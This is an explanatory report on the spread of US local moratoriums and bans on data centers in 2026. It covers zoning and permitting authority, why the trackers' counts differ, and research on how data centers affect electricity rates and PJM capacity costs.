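# US Local Moratoriums and Bans on Data Centers in 2026

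## What data centers are and who decides where they are built

By August 10, 2026, more than 500 US towns, cities and counties had blocked or restricted new data centers, according to *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026). That summer, New York's governor also froze state environmental permits for very large sites for a year, and Texas's governor told state agencies to halt approvals until they had audited demand for power and water. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) notes that most of the local measures were pauses to give officials time to write development standards, rather than outright bans.

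A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. Data centers have existed for decades, but new ones are larger.

### What fills the buildings

The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kilowatts (kW) of power. A rack full of AI chips draws more than 100 kW, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The chips sit close together because they constantly exchange data.

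At that density, air can no longer carry the heat away. Instead, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to equipment outdoors. Some sites then let water evaporate in a cooling tower. Others blow air over refrigerator coils, which uses much less water. A University of Michigan guide for local officials (2026) describes a trade-off between a data center's water use and its energy use, and the cooling technology largely determines the balance between them. The backup generators, usually diesel, are also outdoors and run when the main supply fails. Plans for one site in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 generators. Most of the noise neighbors hear comes from this outdoor equipment.

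AI has made data center campuses larger because the computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold each year. Companies could spread training over many smaller sites, which Epoch AI points out would let them use spare power wherever it exists. But a single site makes training simpler and may cost less to build, and so far the largest sites have kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, power capacity at the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that computing capacity doubles every seven months. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more computing per watt, and companies have used that gain to increase computing rather than reduce power use. The largest sites take less than two years to build on empty land, so a one-year halt lasts more than half as long as construction.

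Growth extends beyond the largest data centers. In May 2026 Deseret News, citing a University of Utah policy institute, reported that average capacity per facility had more than quadrupled in a decade. About 700 data centers were under construction in the US, compared with 3,000 in operation.

### What a megawatt means

The usual measure of a data center is the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The average US household bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2022, according to *How much electricity does an American home use?*, a page from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. That averages 1.2 kW over the 8,760 hours in a year. At full power, a 50 MW data center uses as much electricity as about 41,000 homes, a 100 MW one as much as 81,000, and a 1 GW campus as much as 810,000. Epoch AI rounds to one kilowatt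 per home, which makes a gigawatt equal to a million homes, and calculates that Seattle uses about 1 GW on average.

These are yearly averages. Homes draw much more than 1.2 kW on a hot afternoon and less at night, while a data center's demand is steadier. This report often mentions 50 and 100 MW because rules use them as thresholds. New York's order starts at 50 MW. Data centers that draw more than 100 MW are generally called "hyperscale", though individual laws set their own thresholds. Companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run data centers of this size.

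### One project and its approvals

A proposal in Lysander, New York, would put a 300 MW data center on 120 acres of farmland. At full load, the site would use as much electricity as 244,000 homes. More than 350 residents came to the meeting at which the town board voted for a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government. A company planning a project like this needs land, zoning approval, a power supply and environmental permits, and it may also seek a tax deal. It may pursue several of these at once, and the details differ from state to state.

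When choosing a site, companies consider electricity prices, available land and water, and climate, and they need high-voltage lines and substations, according to the Michigan Municipal League (2026), an association of local governments. They can look in farm counties because distance from customers matters little for most AI uses. A model takes far longer to write an answer than the answer takes to cross the country. Buying the land is the simplest step, since an ordinary private sale needs the owner's agreement but no public agency's approval. The state may not know about the project at this stage. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources, for example, learns of a data center only when the company applies for a permit, and local governments have typically heard of it by then.

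A community can most directly stop a data center through zoning. A zoning code divides a town or county into districts and lists the uses allowed in each. If data centers are a by-right use on the site, officials check the plans against the written rules and must approve a project that complies, even if many people object. If the code requires a special use permit (called a conditional use permit in some states), a local board usually holds a public hearing and judges the case individually. The board can attach conditions or refuse the permit, but it normally has to base a refusal on standards in the code. If the district allows only farms and houses, the company has to ask the elected board to rezone the land, and the board has wide freedom to refuse. In Howell Township, Michigan, a proposal for a $1 billion campus on more than 1,000 acres prompted a six-month moratorium, and the developer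 later withdrew its rezoning request, according to *Moratorium Nation*, a working paper on the law and practice of moratoriums (Bommarito, 2026).

The local body that makes the zoning decision varies by place. In Oakland County, Michigan, it is the city, village or township, according to Oakland County's *Data Centers*, while in Georgia and Iowa it is often the county. Many local governments have recently made it easier for themselves to reject data centers. Tech Policy Press lists Loudoun, Fairfax and Prince George counties in Virginia among those that used to allow data centers by right but now require special permits, which involve site assessments, noise studies and public hearings.

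The company applies for electricity to the local utility, which studies what new equipment a 300 MW customer would require. State utility commissions then have a say over the terms. Michigan's commission approves the contracts under which utilities supply data centers, according to EGLE's *FAQ*, a page from the state's environment department. The commission has also approved one utility's terms for customers above 100 MW, which include 15-year contracts, minimum charges and exit fees. A utility may not be able to refuse a customer permanently, but it can delay service. Bommarito notes that AEP Ohio stopped taking new connection requests from large users in 2023 and resumed in 2025 under revised terms. In some states the energy commission decides where large users may connect, and The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* observes that this effectively determines where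 data centers can go.

The federal role in connecting large customers to the grid is unsettled. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate power transmission but has historically left these connections alone, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC has affirmed that states keep "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail power sales, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposed cutting back power to large users that lacked matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 as an intrusion on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM instead proposed studying large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland,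 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

A company that does not want to wait for a grid connection can install gas turbines on the site. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, started that way. On-site generation makes permitting harder, because large turbines may need major air permits.

State environmental agencies review separate parts of a data center project. *Data Centers*, from Tennessee's environment department (TDEC), says the department does not approve a data center as a whole. Minnesota's pollution agency, the MPCA, likewise states, "We do not decide whether a project is built." Indiana's regulator, IDEM, requires a stormwater permit for construction that disturbs an acre or more, and it may require others for damage to wetlands, for wastewater, and for emissions from generators and cooling towers. An agency can deny a permit, but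 only for reasons within its authority. Oklahoma DEQ's *DEQ Information on Data Centers* explains that the department may deny a permit if the applicant fails to show compliance with the rules. The department has no authority over location, noise or electric rates, and a separate state board controls how much water a site may take. Missouri's department requires major water users to report annually but does not limit water use within the state.

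A state can also waive the usual order and let some work start before it issues permits. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that Michigan issued air and wetland permits for Oracle and OpenAI's $7 billion data center in Saline Township in January 2026, about three months after it gave the developer a waiver to start installing generators.

States can use environmental permits almost as a veto. New York's order withholds them. Pennsylvania requires local consent before it issues state permits, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, a survey by the law firm McGuireWoods. A town's refusal there therefore blocks the state permits too.

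Tax incentives can also affect where data centers are built. Thirty-eight states offer data centers some form of tax incentive, and a city or county may add a local tax break or bargain for something in return. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits for one proposed project, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Officials can refuse a discretionary tax break, which makes the project more expensive and may send the company elsewhere but does not prohibit it. States can also restrict local incentives. Utah passed a law in March 2026 that limits one kind of local subsidy for large data centers, according to Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

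### Where local power over land comes from

In most places, only the zoning authority decides whether a site should have a data center at all. The state grants this authority and can take it back. States have a general power to protect public health, safety and welfare, called the police power, and they delegate parts of it to local governments by statute. Every state has a zoning enabling act, and all of them descend from a model that the US Commerce Department first printed in 1924. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926 in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, reasoning that a use can be harmless in one place and a nuisance in another, like "a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard." Courts have since deferred to local zoning choices as long as their merits are "fairly debatable."

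When state statutes don't address a local power, whether a locality has it depends on the state's default rule. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers that the state has granted, expressly or by necessary implication. Under home rule, a locality may act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two. Michigan, for example, gives its cities home rule but limits its townships to the powers in state statutes.

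Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium because the state's Supreme Court had ruled in 1975 that Virginia's zoning statutes conferred no such power. It removed by-right approval instead. Pennsylvania's high court held in 2001 that the power to enact zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes that expressly allow local moratoriums. Bommarito argues that local pauses closely follow these legal differences, with many in Ohio, Michigan and Georgia and none in Virginia as of April 2026. The location of new proposals explains part of that pattern, as he also says, but it cannot explain the absence of pauses in Virginia.

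A state can also take back authority it gave local governments. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from limiting certain data center projects "in any way." South Dakota, by contrast, barred the state from limiting local authority over data centers, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. A state can also involve one of its own agencies. In Utah, the county commission and a state agency, the Military Installation Development Authority, both approved a proposed 9 GW campus in Box Elder County.

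Many rural counties had the power to zone but no rules for data centers. Their codes had categories for warehouses, offices and light industry, and a hyperscale data center fits none of them well. One building may cover 250,000 square feet, like a warehouse, but it can use up to 50 times as much power per square foot as a typical commercial building, runs day and night, and may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers. Bommarito found that this gap was the reason local governments cited most often for a moratorium. Without a suitable category, a county risks classifying a project under one written for something much smaller. Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, pass on a warning from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, to watch for applications with vague descriptions such as "light industrial."

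### Moratorium, ban and restriction

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications for a kind of development, normally while officials study it and write rules. A ban prohibits the development with no end date. A restriction limits data centers without prohibiting them, for example through a minimum distance from homes, a noise limit or a special permit requirement like Loudoun's. Headlines often don't distinguish between these measures. Stan's headline, for example, uses "bans" for a count that includes all three.

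A town can adopt a moratorium first and a ban later. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Data centers between those sizes then became possible again. State law may allow a moratorium but not a ban. Michigan's zoning act does not let local governments ban data centers as a land use, according to WKAR's *Michigan towns grappling with data centers get new planning guide* (2026), but dozens of Michigan communities have adopted moratoriums.

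A moratorium normally doesn't shut down existing data centers. When DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted a 100-day pause in 2025, it stopped handling data center applications for rezonings, building permits and business licenses, but data centers already operating lawfully could continue.

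## How many places have acted, and why the counts differ

The best estimate is that roughly 500 US towns, cities and counties had a pause or ban on new data centers by late summer 2026, but totals published from July to October range from 54 to more than 1,000. No central system collects local measures, so news outlets, nonprofits and companies compile their own lists and count different things.

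### From a few pauses to 500

The earliest measures came in 2018, when a handful of places in Washington State paused new cryptocurrency mining operations, which are buildings full of computers that earn digital currency by doing calculations around the clock. Bommarito's inventory shows almost no further moratoriums through 2023, then a sharp rise in 2025 and a much steeper one in early 2026, driven by data center proposals.

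A tracker run by the firm Interconnected Capital shows a similar climb, from eight moratoriums in May 2025 to 78 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. In spring 2026 the tracker covered 69 jurisdictions, with 14 new measures between March and April.

The totals grew fastest that summer. In late June, The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* gave the first count from a larger search of legal documents and local news. That count went back to 2023, but Chang (2026) noted in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that the vast majority of the measures dated from 2026. By the start of August, the total had passed 500, according to The Information's *Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*. Local governments passed more than 150 of these measures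 in July, many in emergency meetings.

Some of the measures that raised the count from 300 to 500 may not have been new. Adding July's 150 to June's 300 gives only 450. All three figures are rounded minimums, so the gap of 50 may mean little, but reporters who keep searching also find older measures they missed. Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers* called the growth exponential, but two totals are not enough to show that.

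The July figure is better evidence of a surge because it counts measures by when they passed. A separate review by Heatmap News, an energy and climate news outlet, also suggests a surge. It found more than 530 restrictive local laws, nearly 190 of them adopted since June 1, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*. In both counts, about a third of the measures were adopted that summer.

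Public discussion of moratoriums also grew. GatherGov, a company that monitors local government meetings and markets the results to developers, searched meeting records for the phrase "data center moratorium". Its *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) shows that mentions were close to zero in mid-2025, passed 100 a month in early 2026 and exceeded 800 a month by summer. They were still rising in August.

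New adoptions may have slowed after July. Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers: Weekly Briefing*, reported eight new moratoriums in the week of September 14–18, compared with an average of about 34 a week in July. But the September figure covers only one week and comes from a different source, which may have missed some.

On October 7, Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported that nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or ban. Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026) reported on November 11 that several cities had taken further steps after the November 3 elections. Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, voted 5–0 to extend its pause to June 30, 2027, which does not add a place to the count. The year's local ballot measures cannot simply be added to the total either, because some of them were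 not votes on restrictions. Voters favored tighter control in 46 of the 47 decided by November 4, but some of those votes only defeated proposals that would have encouraged data centers.

### What each tracker counts

The totals do not form a single series, because the trackers use different units and rules. Scripps News's October total is slightly lower than The Information's in August, and well below GatherGov's 632 in September. The highest August figure, nearly 700, comes from the FracTracker Alliance, a group that maps energy and data center development. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026), written for the rural news outlet the Daily Yonder, analyzes FracTracker's list.

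| Tracker | Date (2026) | Total | Unit | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moratorium Nation*, by Bommarito | April | 222 | Moratorium measures | Data centers, crypto mining, batteries, solar and wind; pending and ended measures |
| Interconnected Capital, in Tom's Hardware | Spring | 69 | Places | 50 active pauses and 4 permanent bans; the rest proposed, under discussion or expired |
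| The Information | Start of August | 500+ | Active bans | Temporary and permanent bans |
| Heatmap News, in The Next Web | August | 530+ | Local laws | Restrictive laws in 42 states |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | August | 76 | Local governments | Attempted moratoriums and bans, most of them successful |
| FracTracker Alliance, in Tilton | August | Nearly 700 | Local measures | Bans, moratoriums, zoning updates and other limits; 84% enacted |
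| GatherGov, in Adhikari | September 10 | 632 | Places | Adopted and extended moratoriums, proposed ordinances and staff studies |
| Scripps News | October 7 | Nearly 500 | Places | Moratoriums and bans that have passed |

More than half of the places in GatherGov's total were considering a moratorium but had not adopted one. GatherGov reported in its headline that 632 jurisdictions had "hit pause", but only 270 had adopted a moratorium and 25 had extended one. Another 120 had formally introduced an ordinance, and 232 had ordered a staff study or legal review. (These add up to more than 632, so some places must fall into two groups.) GatherGov's wider figure of 1,030 covers places with any moratorium-related activity in a public meeting, including 172 where residents had asked for a pause and officials had not yet acted. Adhikari found that a staff study leads to adoption more often than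 not, so 632 is more useful as a forecast than as a count of pauses. GatherGov sorted places into stages with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

State totals can also mix measures that have passed with proposals. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, reported at least 26 California resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, including some that were only proposals.

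Counts of active measures also fall when pauses end. Most pauses last six to 18 months, and 12 months is the most common initial term. Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse after passing data center regulations, so it would drop off a list of active pauses even though it now has permanent rules. DeKalb County has extended its 100-day pause through March 2027. In Bommarito's April inventory, 50 of the 222 measures had expired or been replaced or rescinded, and 24 were pending, which left 148 in force.

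Expirations probably do not explain why the October total was lower than August's. GatherGov found only three expired moratoriums and five repeals in 2026 through early September, along with nine places, including Cheyenne, Little Rock and Tallahassee, that had rejected a proposal. A larger group of one-year moratoriums, from July 2026, will expire in mid-2027 unless local governments extend them. The number of active pauses could then drop quickly, even if many of those places have adopted strict permanent rules by then.

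Some trackers also count softer rules. The Next Web points out that many local measures are limits on noise, water use or distance from homes, which developers can design around. FracTracker's list includes zoning updates, though Tilton calls all of its entries "bans". The National League of Cities counts 76 local governments that attempted a moratorium or ban and, separately, at least 28 that have passed data center ordinances.

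A count of laws can also exceed a count of places. Rio Grande County, Colorado, counts as one place but has two laws, because it passed a one-year moratorium and a separate ban on hyperscale data centers in the same action.

The lowest totals are mostly incomplete or out of date. The National League of Cities, which describes its list as unfinished, counted 76 attempts nationwide, but Route Fifty cites a Georgia Tech center that found almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. The League also lists three permanent bans in the country, while The Information found four in the Florida Panhandle. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, identified 54 local moratoriums in a report of July 29, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). The Information counted more than 500 within days of that report. The nonprofit Good Jobs First already had more than 54 in May, according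 to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so the July report may have relied on a list from the spring. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* also used an outdated figure, which The Information's count had passed in June.

GatherGov's count of 295 adopted or extended moratoriums is harder to dismiss because it comes from meeting records. The company monitors about 9,700 cities and counties and counts only measures adopted or extended since January 2026, so it misses earlier pauses that were not renewed and pauses in places it does not monitor. The late start can explain only a small part of the gap with The Information's count of 500, since most of those measures also date from 2026. The rest probably comes from differences in which places each tracker covers and what it counts as a ban. The 295 places are about 3% of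 the cities and counties GatherGov monitors, so most local governments had not adopted a pause even as pauses spread rapidly.

### Where the measures are

Local governments have acted in most of the country. Heatmap News found restrictive laws in 42 states, and Aton reported in early August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. But the measures are concentrated in the Midwest and South, which together had more than 400 of the 500-plus active measures in The Information's count and nearly three-quarters of the moratoriums adopted in July. Developers have started some of the country's largest data centers in these regions, where farmland is cheap and officials have courted developers. Tech Brew found that most bans are in states that already have data centers.

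The South was catching up with the Midwest during the summer. Georgia, Florida and Tennessee adopted the most moratoriums in July. Florida moved fastest, passing 14 of its 23 active measures that month, and 15 more Florida jurisdictions were considering one at the start of August. Nearly all the July measures were county-wide, so they cover more land than the town moratoriums common in Ohio and New Jersey. States with more measures therefore don't necessarily have more land off limits.

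GatherGov's ranking in September put Georgia first with 45 jurisdictions, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. These figures include proposals and studies, so they partly show where pauses may come next. Farther west, The Information found more than 40 local actions on the Great Plains since the start of the year and more than 19 bans in Colorado, where water scarcity is a particular concern. Utah and New Mexico were beginning to add limits.

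Within states, pauses often cluster in neighboring places, partly because officials copy each other. In 88 of the 1,030 jurisdictions where GatherGov found activity, someone at a meeting cited another place's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. El Monte, California, used neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template when it considered a pause. In Florida, Gilchrist County's commissioners discussed Jackson County's permanent ban and told their attorney to explore something similar. Some examples came from much farther away, such as New York's statewide halt, which people brought up at a meeting in Ottawa, Kansas.

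Adhikari calls this contagion and advises developers to treat any county next to one with a moratorium as higher risk. The meeting records show copying, but not how much of the clustering it explains. Neighboring counties may also share a utility, a water source or a developer looking for land, and could reach the same decision independently.

The measures are also mostly in metropolitan areas. Only 25% of the nearly 700 that Tilton examined were in rural areas, where developers plan to put two-thirds of new facilities. One likely reason is that data centers have been in metropolitan areas for decades but are newer to rural areas. Rural residents may also find it harder to organize, because many have no local newspaper and developers disclose little about their projects. In June, 129 of the 474 Facebook groups opposing data centers (27%) were in rural areas, which is close to the rural share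 of the measures.

These percentages probably overstate the contrast. Tilton classifies whole counties as rural or metropolitan, so farmland on the edge of a city can count as metropolitan. Lysander, New York, for example, is in the Syracuse metropolitan area, but the data center proposed there would be built on farmland. Rural moratoriums are also easier to miss if a tracker depends on news reports. The Information found moratoriums in thinly populated parts of Iowa and Nebraska that had received little media coverage.

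## Electricity bills and grid capacity

In early summer 2026, 53% of respondents to a Heatmap Pro poll blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, up from 28% a year earlier, according to *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank. Data centers have added billions of dollars to power costs in PJM, the regional grid that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. Nationwide, though, their effect on household rates over the past decade has been small, and researchers disagree about whether data centers raised or lowered those rates.

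### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

An electric bill has a supply part, which pays for the electricity, and a delivery part, which pays for the lines and substations that carry it. Data centers can raise both.

A new data center can raise the wholesale price, which is what utilities pay for power. Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first, and in most regional markets the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all. If a data center's demand brings a costlier plant into use, every buyer in the area pays more. The increase is small when cheap plants are idle and large when nearly every plant is already running.

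Data centers can also raise the price of capacity. In some regions, utilities pay power plants to be available in a future year, on top of paying for the electricity they produce. PJM sets this payment in an auction. It forecasts peak demand for the year, adds a reserve and tries to buy enough capacity to cover the total. Every winning plant in an area gets the same price, so a higher forecast raises payments to old plants as well as new ones. The forecast includes unbuilt data centers, so customers can pay for the capacity to serve them before they use any power.

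A large data center may need new high-voltage lines and substations. Its operator often pays for the equipment that only it uses, while the utility spreads the cost of strengthening the wider network over all its customers. The utility recovers that cost over decades, so if the data center closes early or uses much less power than planned, other customers may have to cover its share.

### Illustration: a $500 million upgrade

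Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for one data center. Financing, taxes and upkeep cost 12% of that a year, or $60 million. If the data center pays 60% ($36 million), other customers pay the remaining $24 million, or $24 a year per household if it is split among a million households.

If the data center closes after five years and no other large user replaces it, the households owe the full $60 million, or $60 each. But the data center could also lower their bills. If it pays $70 million a year because its rates also cover part of the existing grid, the utility could use the extra $10 million to cut each household's bill by $10. These numbers are invented, and a real utility would also charge businesses a share.

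### Capacity costs in PJM

The best evidence that data centers have raised bills comes from PJM's capacity auctions. The price of keeping one megawatt available for a day rose from $28.92 in 2024–25 to $329.17 in 2026–27, according to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for the Illinois consumer group Citizens Utility Board.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, compares what customers owe after each capacity auction with its estimate of what they would have owed without data centers. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the 2028–29 auction, or 38.2%, to data centers. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports total charges of $63.6 billion over the last four auctions, of which data centers added $29.4 billion, or nearly half.

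Most of that money went toward demand that did not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, which covered 2027–28, data centers added $6.5 billion to costs, about $6.2 billion of it from ones not yet built, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Forecast data centers raised the price in that auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised it by only 4%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). All the capacity PJM bought cost roughly $47 billion over three years, and the monitor attributed $21.3 billion of that to forecast data centers. The *Watchdog* headline wrongly gives the full $47 billion as the cost of unbuilt data centers.

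Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh, a thousand kilowatt-hours) in the first half of 2026, and the monitor attributed $11.11 of that to data centers through capacity charges. A household that uses the national average of 10.8 MWh a year would pay about $120 more annually if its supplier passed on the whole amount. Many households will pay less. According to BTW Media, PJM cautions that the auction total is not the final cost to customers, because some utilities own power plants or have separate contracts for capacity.

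Data centers do not explain most of the recent jump in PJM's wholesale costs. The total rose $38 per MWh between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and $23 of that was for energy rather than capacity. Most of the energy increase came from a price spike in January and February. From March to June, energy cost less than $50 per MWh, about the same as the average for the first half of 2025. However, the monitor's estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026), so their full effect is probably larger than $11.11.

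Research funded by the data center industry supports the claim that data centers raised capacity prices. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a white paper by the energy consultancy E3, attributes about half of the price increase between the 2024–25 and 2025–26 auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centers. It attributes the rest to power plant retirements, changes in market design and other limits on supply. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the paper, according to Energy Central's *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?*.

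Higher prices have not brought PJM enough capacity. PJM fell about 210 MW short of its reserve target in the 2026–27 auction and about 6,520 MW short in the 2027–28 auction, according to Utility Dive. For 2028–29 the gap was 6,831 MW, although the price reached the $325 limit that federal regulators had approved. A shortfall leaves PJM with less backup when plants fail on very hot or cold days, though it does not make blackouts certain. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. The report found that obstacles outside the market prevent companies from building power plants fast enough, so higher prices alone may not close the gap.

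The size of the shortfall also depends on whether the forecast is right. PJM's forecast for the 2028–29 auction included 21.5 GW of data centers, 16.4 GW of which was beyond the demand already in its figures. If companies cancel many of those projects, customers will have paid for reserves they did not need.

Blocking a data center does not shield a community from higher bills, Sherman explains, because utilities share delivery costs across their whole territory and capacity auctions cover many states. If the developer moves to another county in PJM, the regional forecast stays the same. Hundreds of local moratoriums could lower capacity prices if they led PJM to reduce its forecast, but customers across the region would benefit, including those in places without a moratorium.

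### Wholesale prices in the rest of the country

Outside PJM, the evidence comes mostly from models. *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), simulates how each region would run its power plants hour by hour with and without data centers. It estimates that existing data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide between 2021 and 2025, and by much more where they cluster. By 2028, the increase could reach 20% with moderate construction, or 50% if companies build what they have proposed and use it heavily.

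The wide range partly reflects poor data. Kay and colleagues had power capacity figures for only about two-thirds of data centers and no figures for actual electricity use. Their estimate for 2021–2025 also takes the existing power plants as given, so it does not account for plants that companies built because they expected data centers to buy the power. It is a better guide to the first few years after a surge in demand than to the long run. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because bills also include delivery charges.

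*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates how 371 announced projects, with a combined demand of 38.9 GW by 2030, would affect households in Texas, assuming the cheapest mix of new power plants and lines is built to serve them. Under 2023 weather, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or roughly $15 a month at the national average use of about 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and new transmission accounts for the other 32%.

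The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather year. It fell to 0.92 cents in the 2023 case when the model could put gas plants next to the data centers, mainly because wholesale prices rose less. Zhou and colleagues describe these as modeled effects, not forecasts. They assume every announced project goes ahead, which is doubtful given that the state's governor has ordered an audit of the demand.

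A data center's location also made a large difference to the grid. Without new plants or lines, adding 5 gigawatts of demand in Houston or Austin left at most 140 gigawatt-hours unmet over the season. The same demand at Childress, in rural northwest Texas, left 18,700 gigawatt-hours unmet. Even with the cheapest mix of new plants and lines, serving Childress cost nearly twice as much as serving Austin. Local pauses could therefore raise costs for everyone if they pushed projects from places with strong grid connections to places with weak ones.

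### Why large users can also lower rates

Much of what customers pay covers fixed costs, such as poles and wires, which stay about the same however much power customers use. A large, steady user helps pay those costs. If it pays the utility more than the utility spends to serve it, other customers' rates can fall, as in the $70 million case above.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tested whether this happened. Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities. Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, so a simple comparison of states could make data centers appear to lower prices even if they had no effect. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates, so states with more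 planned highway attracted more data centers for a reason that has little to do with current electricity prices.

They reported that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household rates by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 12.1%. But their coefficient of −0.035 applies to the logarithm of capacity, so doubling capacity implies a drop of about 2.4%. For 2019–2024 alone, the effect was half as large. Ordinary comparisons within states or regions, without the highway data, showed almost no effect.

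The result assumes that, among states with similar populations and economies, the 1947 highway plan affects electricity prices only through data centers. This is debatable because states with long highways also tend to be large and spread out, which affects the cost of delivering power. The study is better evidence that data centers did not cause a large nationwide price increase before 2025 than that they lowered prices.

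Ryu and Hiatt, researchers at the University of Southern California, found a small increase instead. They compared wholesale prices before and after new data centers opened, and separately tracked retail rates at individual utilities from 2015 to 2025. According to an NCEA brief that Hiatt co-wrote, wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data center opened in one of the 55 pricing zones they studied. When a utility's data center capacity doubled, household rates rose by 0.62%, or less than $1 a month for a typical home. The retail figure is a correlation, and fast-growing areas might have had both more data centers and higher rates for other reasons.

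Only customers of electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities saw a clear increase. Investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of retail customers, showed no statistically significant effect, perhaps because they are larger and can better protect themselves against changes in wholesale prices. Cooperatives serve large rural areas, so residents of farm counties may have more reason to worry about their rates than the national average suggests.

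Much of the conflict between these findings and the PJM estimates is due to timing. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, when PJM's capacity price was still low. Their result applies where the grid has spare capacity or utilities can add supply cheaply, and where the data center stays long enough to pay for its equipment. They warn that the result could reverse if gas turbines and transformers are in short supply, or if utilities build for data centers that never arrive. PJM now has too little supply, and its forecast includes many unbuilt projects. In earlier data, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states with growing demand tended to have smaller rate increases, but E3 notes that the PJM region was already an exception.

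### Special rates for very large users

The main remedy is a separate utility rate for very large customers. It usually requires a long contract and a minimum payment, which the data center owes even if it uses less power than it reserved. Many of these rates, such as Michigan's, also include a fee for ending the contract early. Watten and colleagues list Kansas and Delaware among the other states that have pursued such commitments.

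In the $500 million illustration, a 15-year minimum payment of $36 million would keep each household's cost at $24 a year after the data center closed in year five, instead of letting it rise to $60. The protection would end in year 15, when the utility might still have decades of costs to recover. If the company went bankrupt, customers' only protection would be any deposit the utility had collected or any guarantee it had obtained from a stronger company.

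Several states have passed similar protections. According to McGuireWoods' *Data Center Legislation*, Florida and Tennessee enacted laws in May 2026 that stop utilities from shifting data centers' infrastructure costs to other customers, though Tennessee's protects only households. Oklahoma now requires separate rates and terms for large data centers. New Jersey created a class for large users and lets data centers reduce the capacity they must pay for by funding efficiency programs and storage for other customers. South Dakota requires data centers to pay the full cost of supplying their electricity, according to S&P Global analysts Thompson and Richesin (2026).

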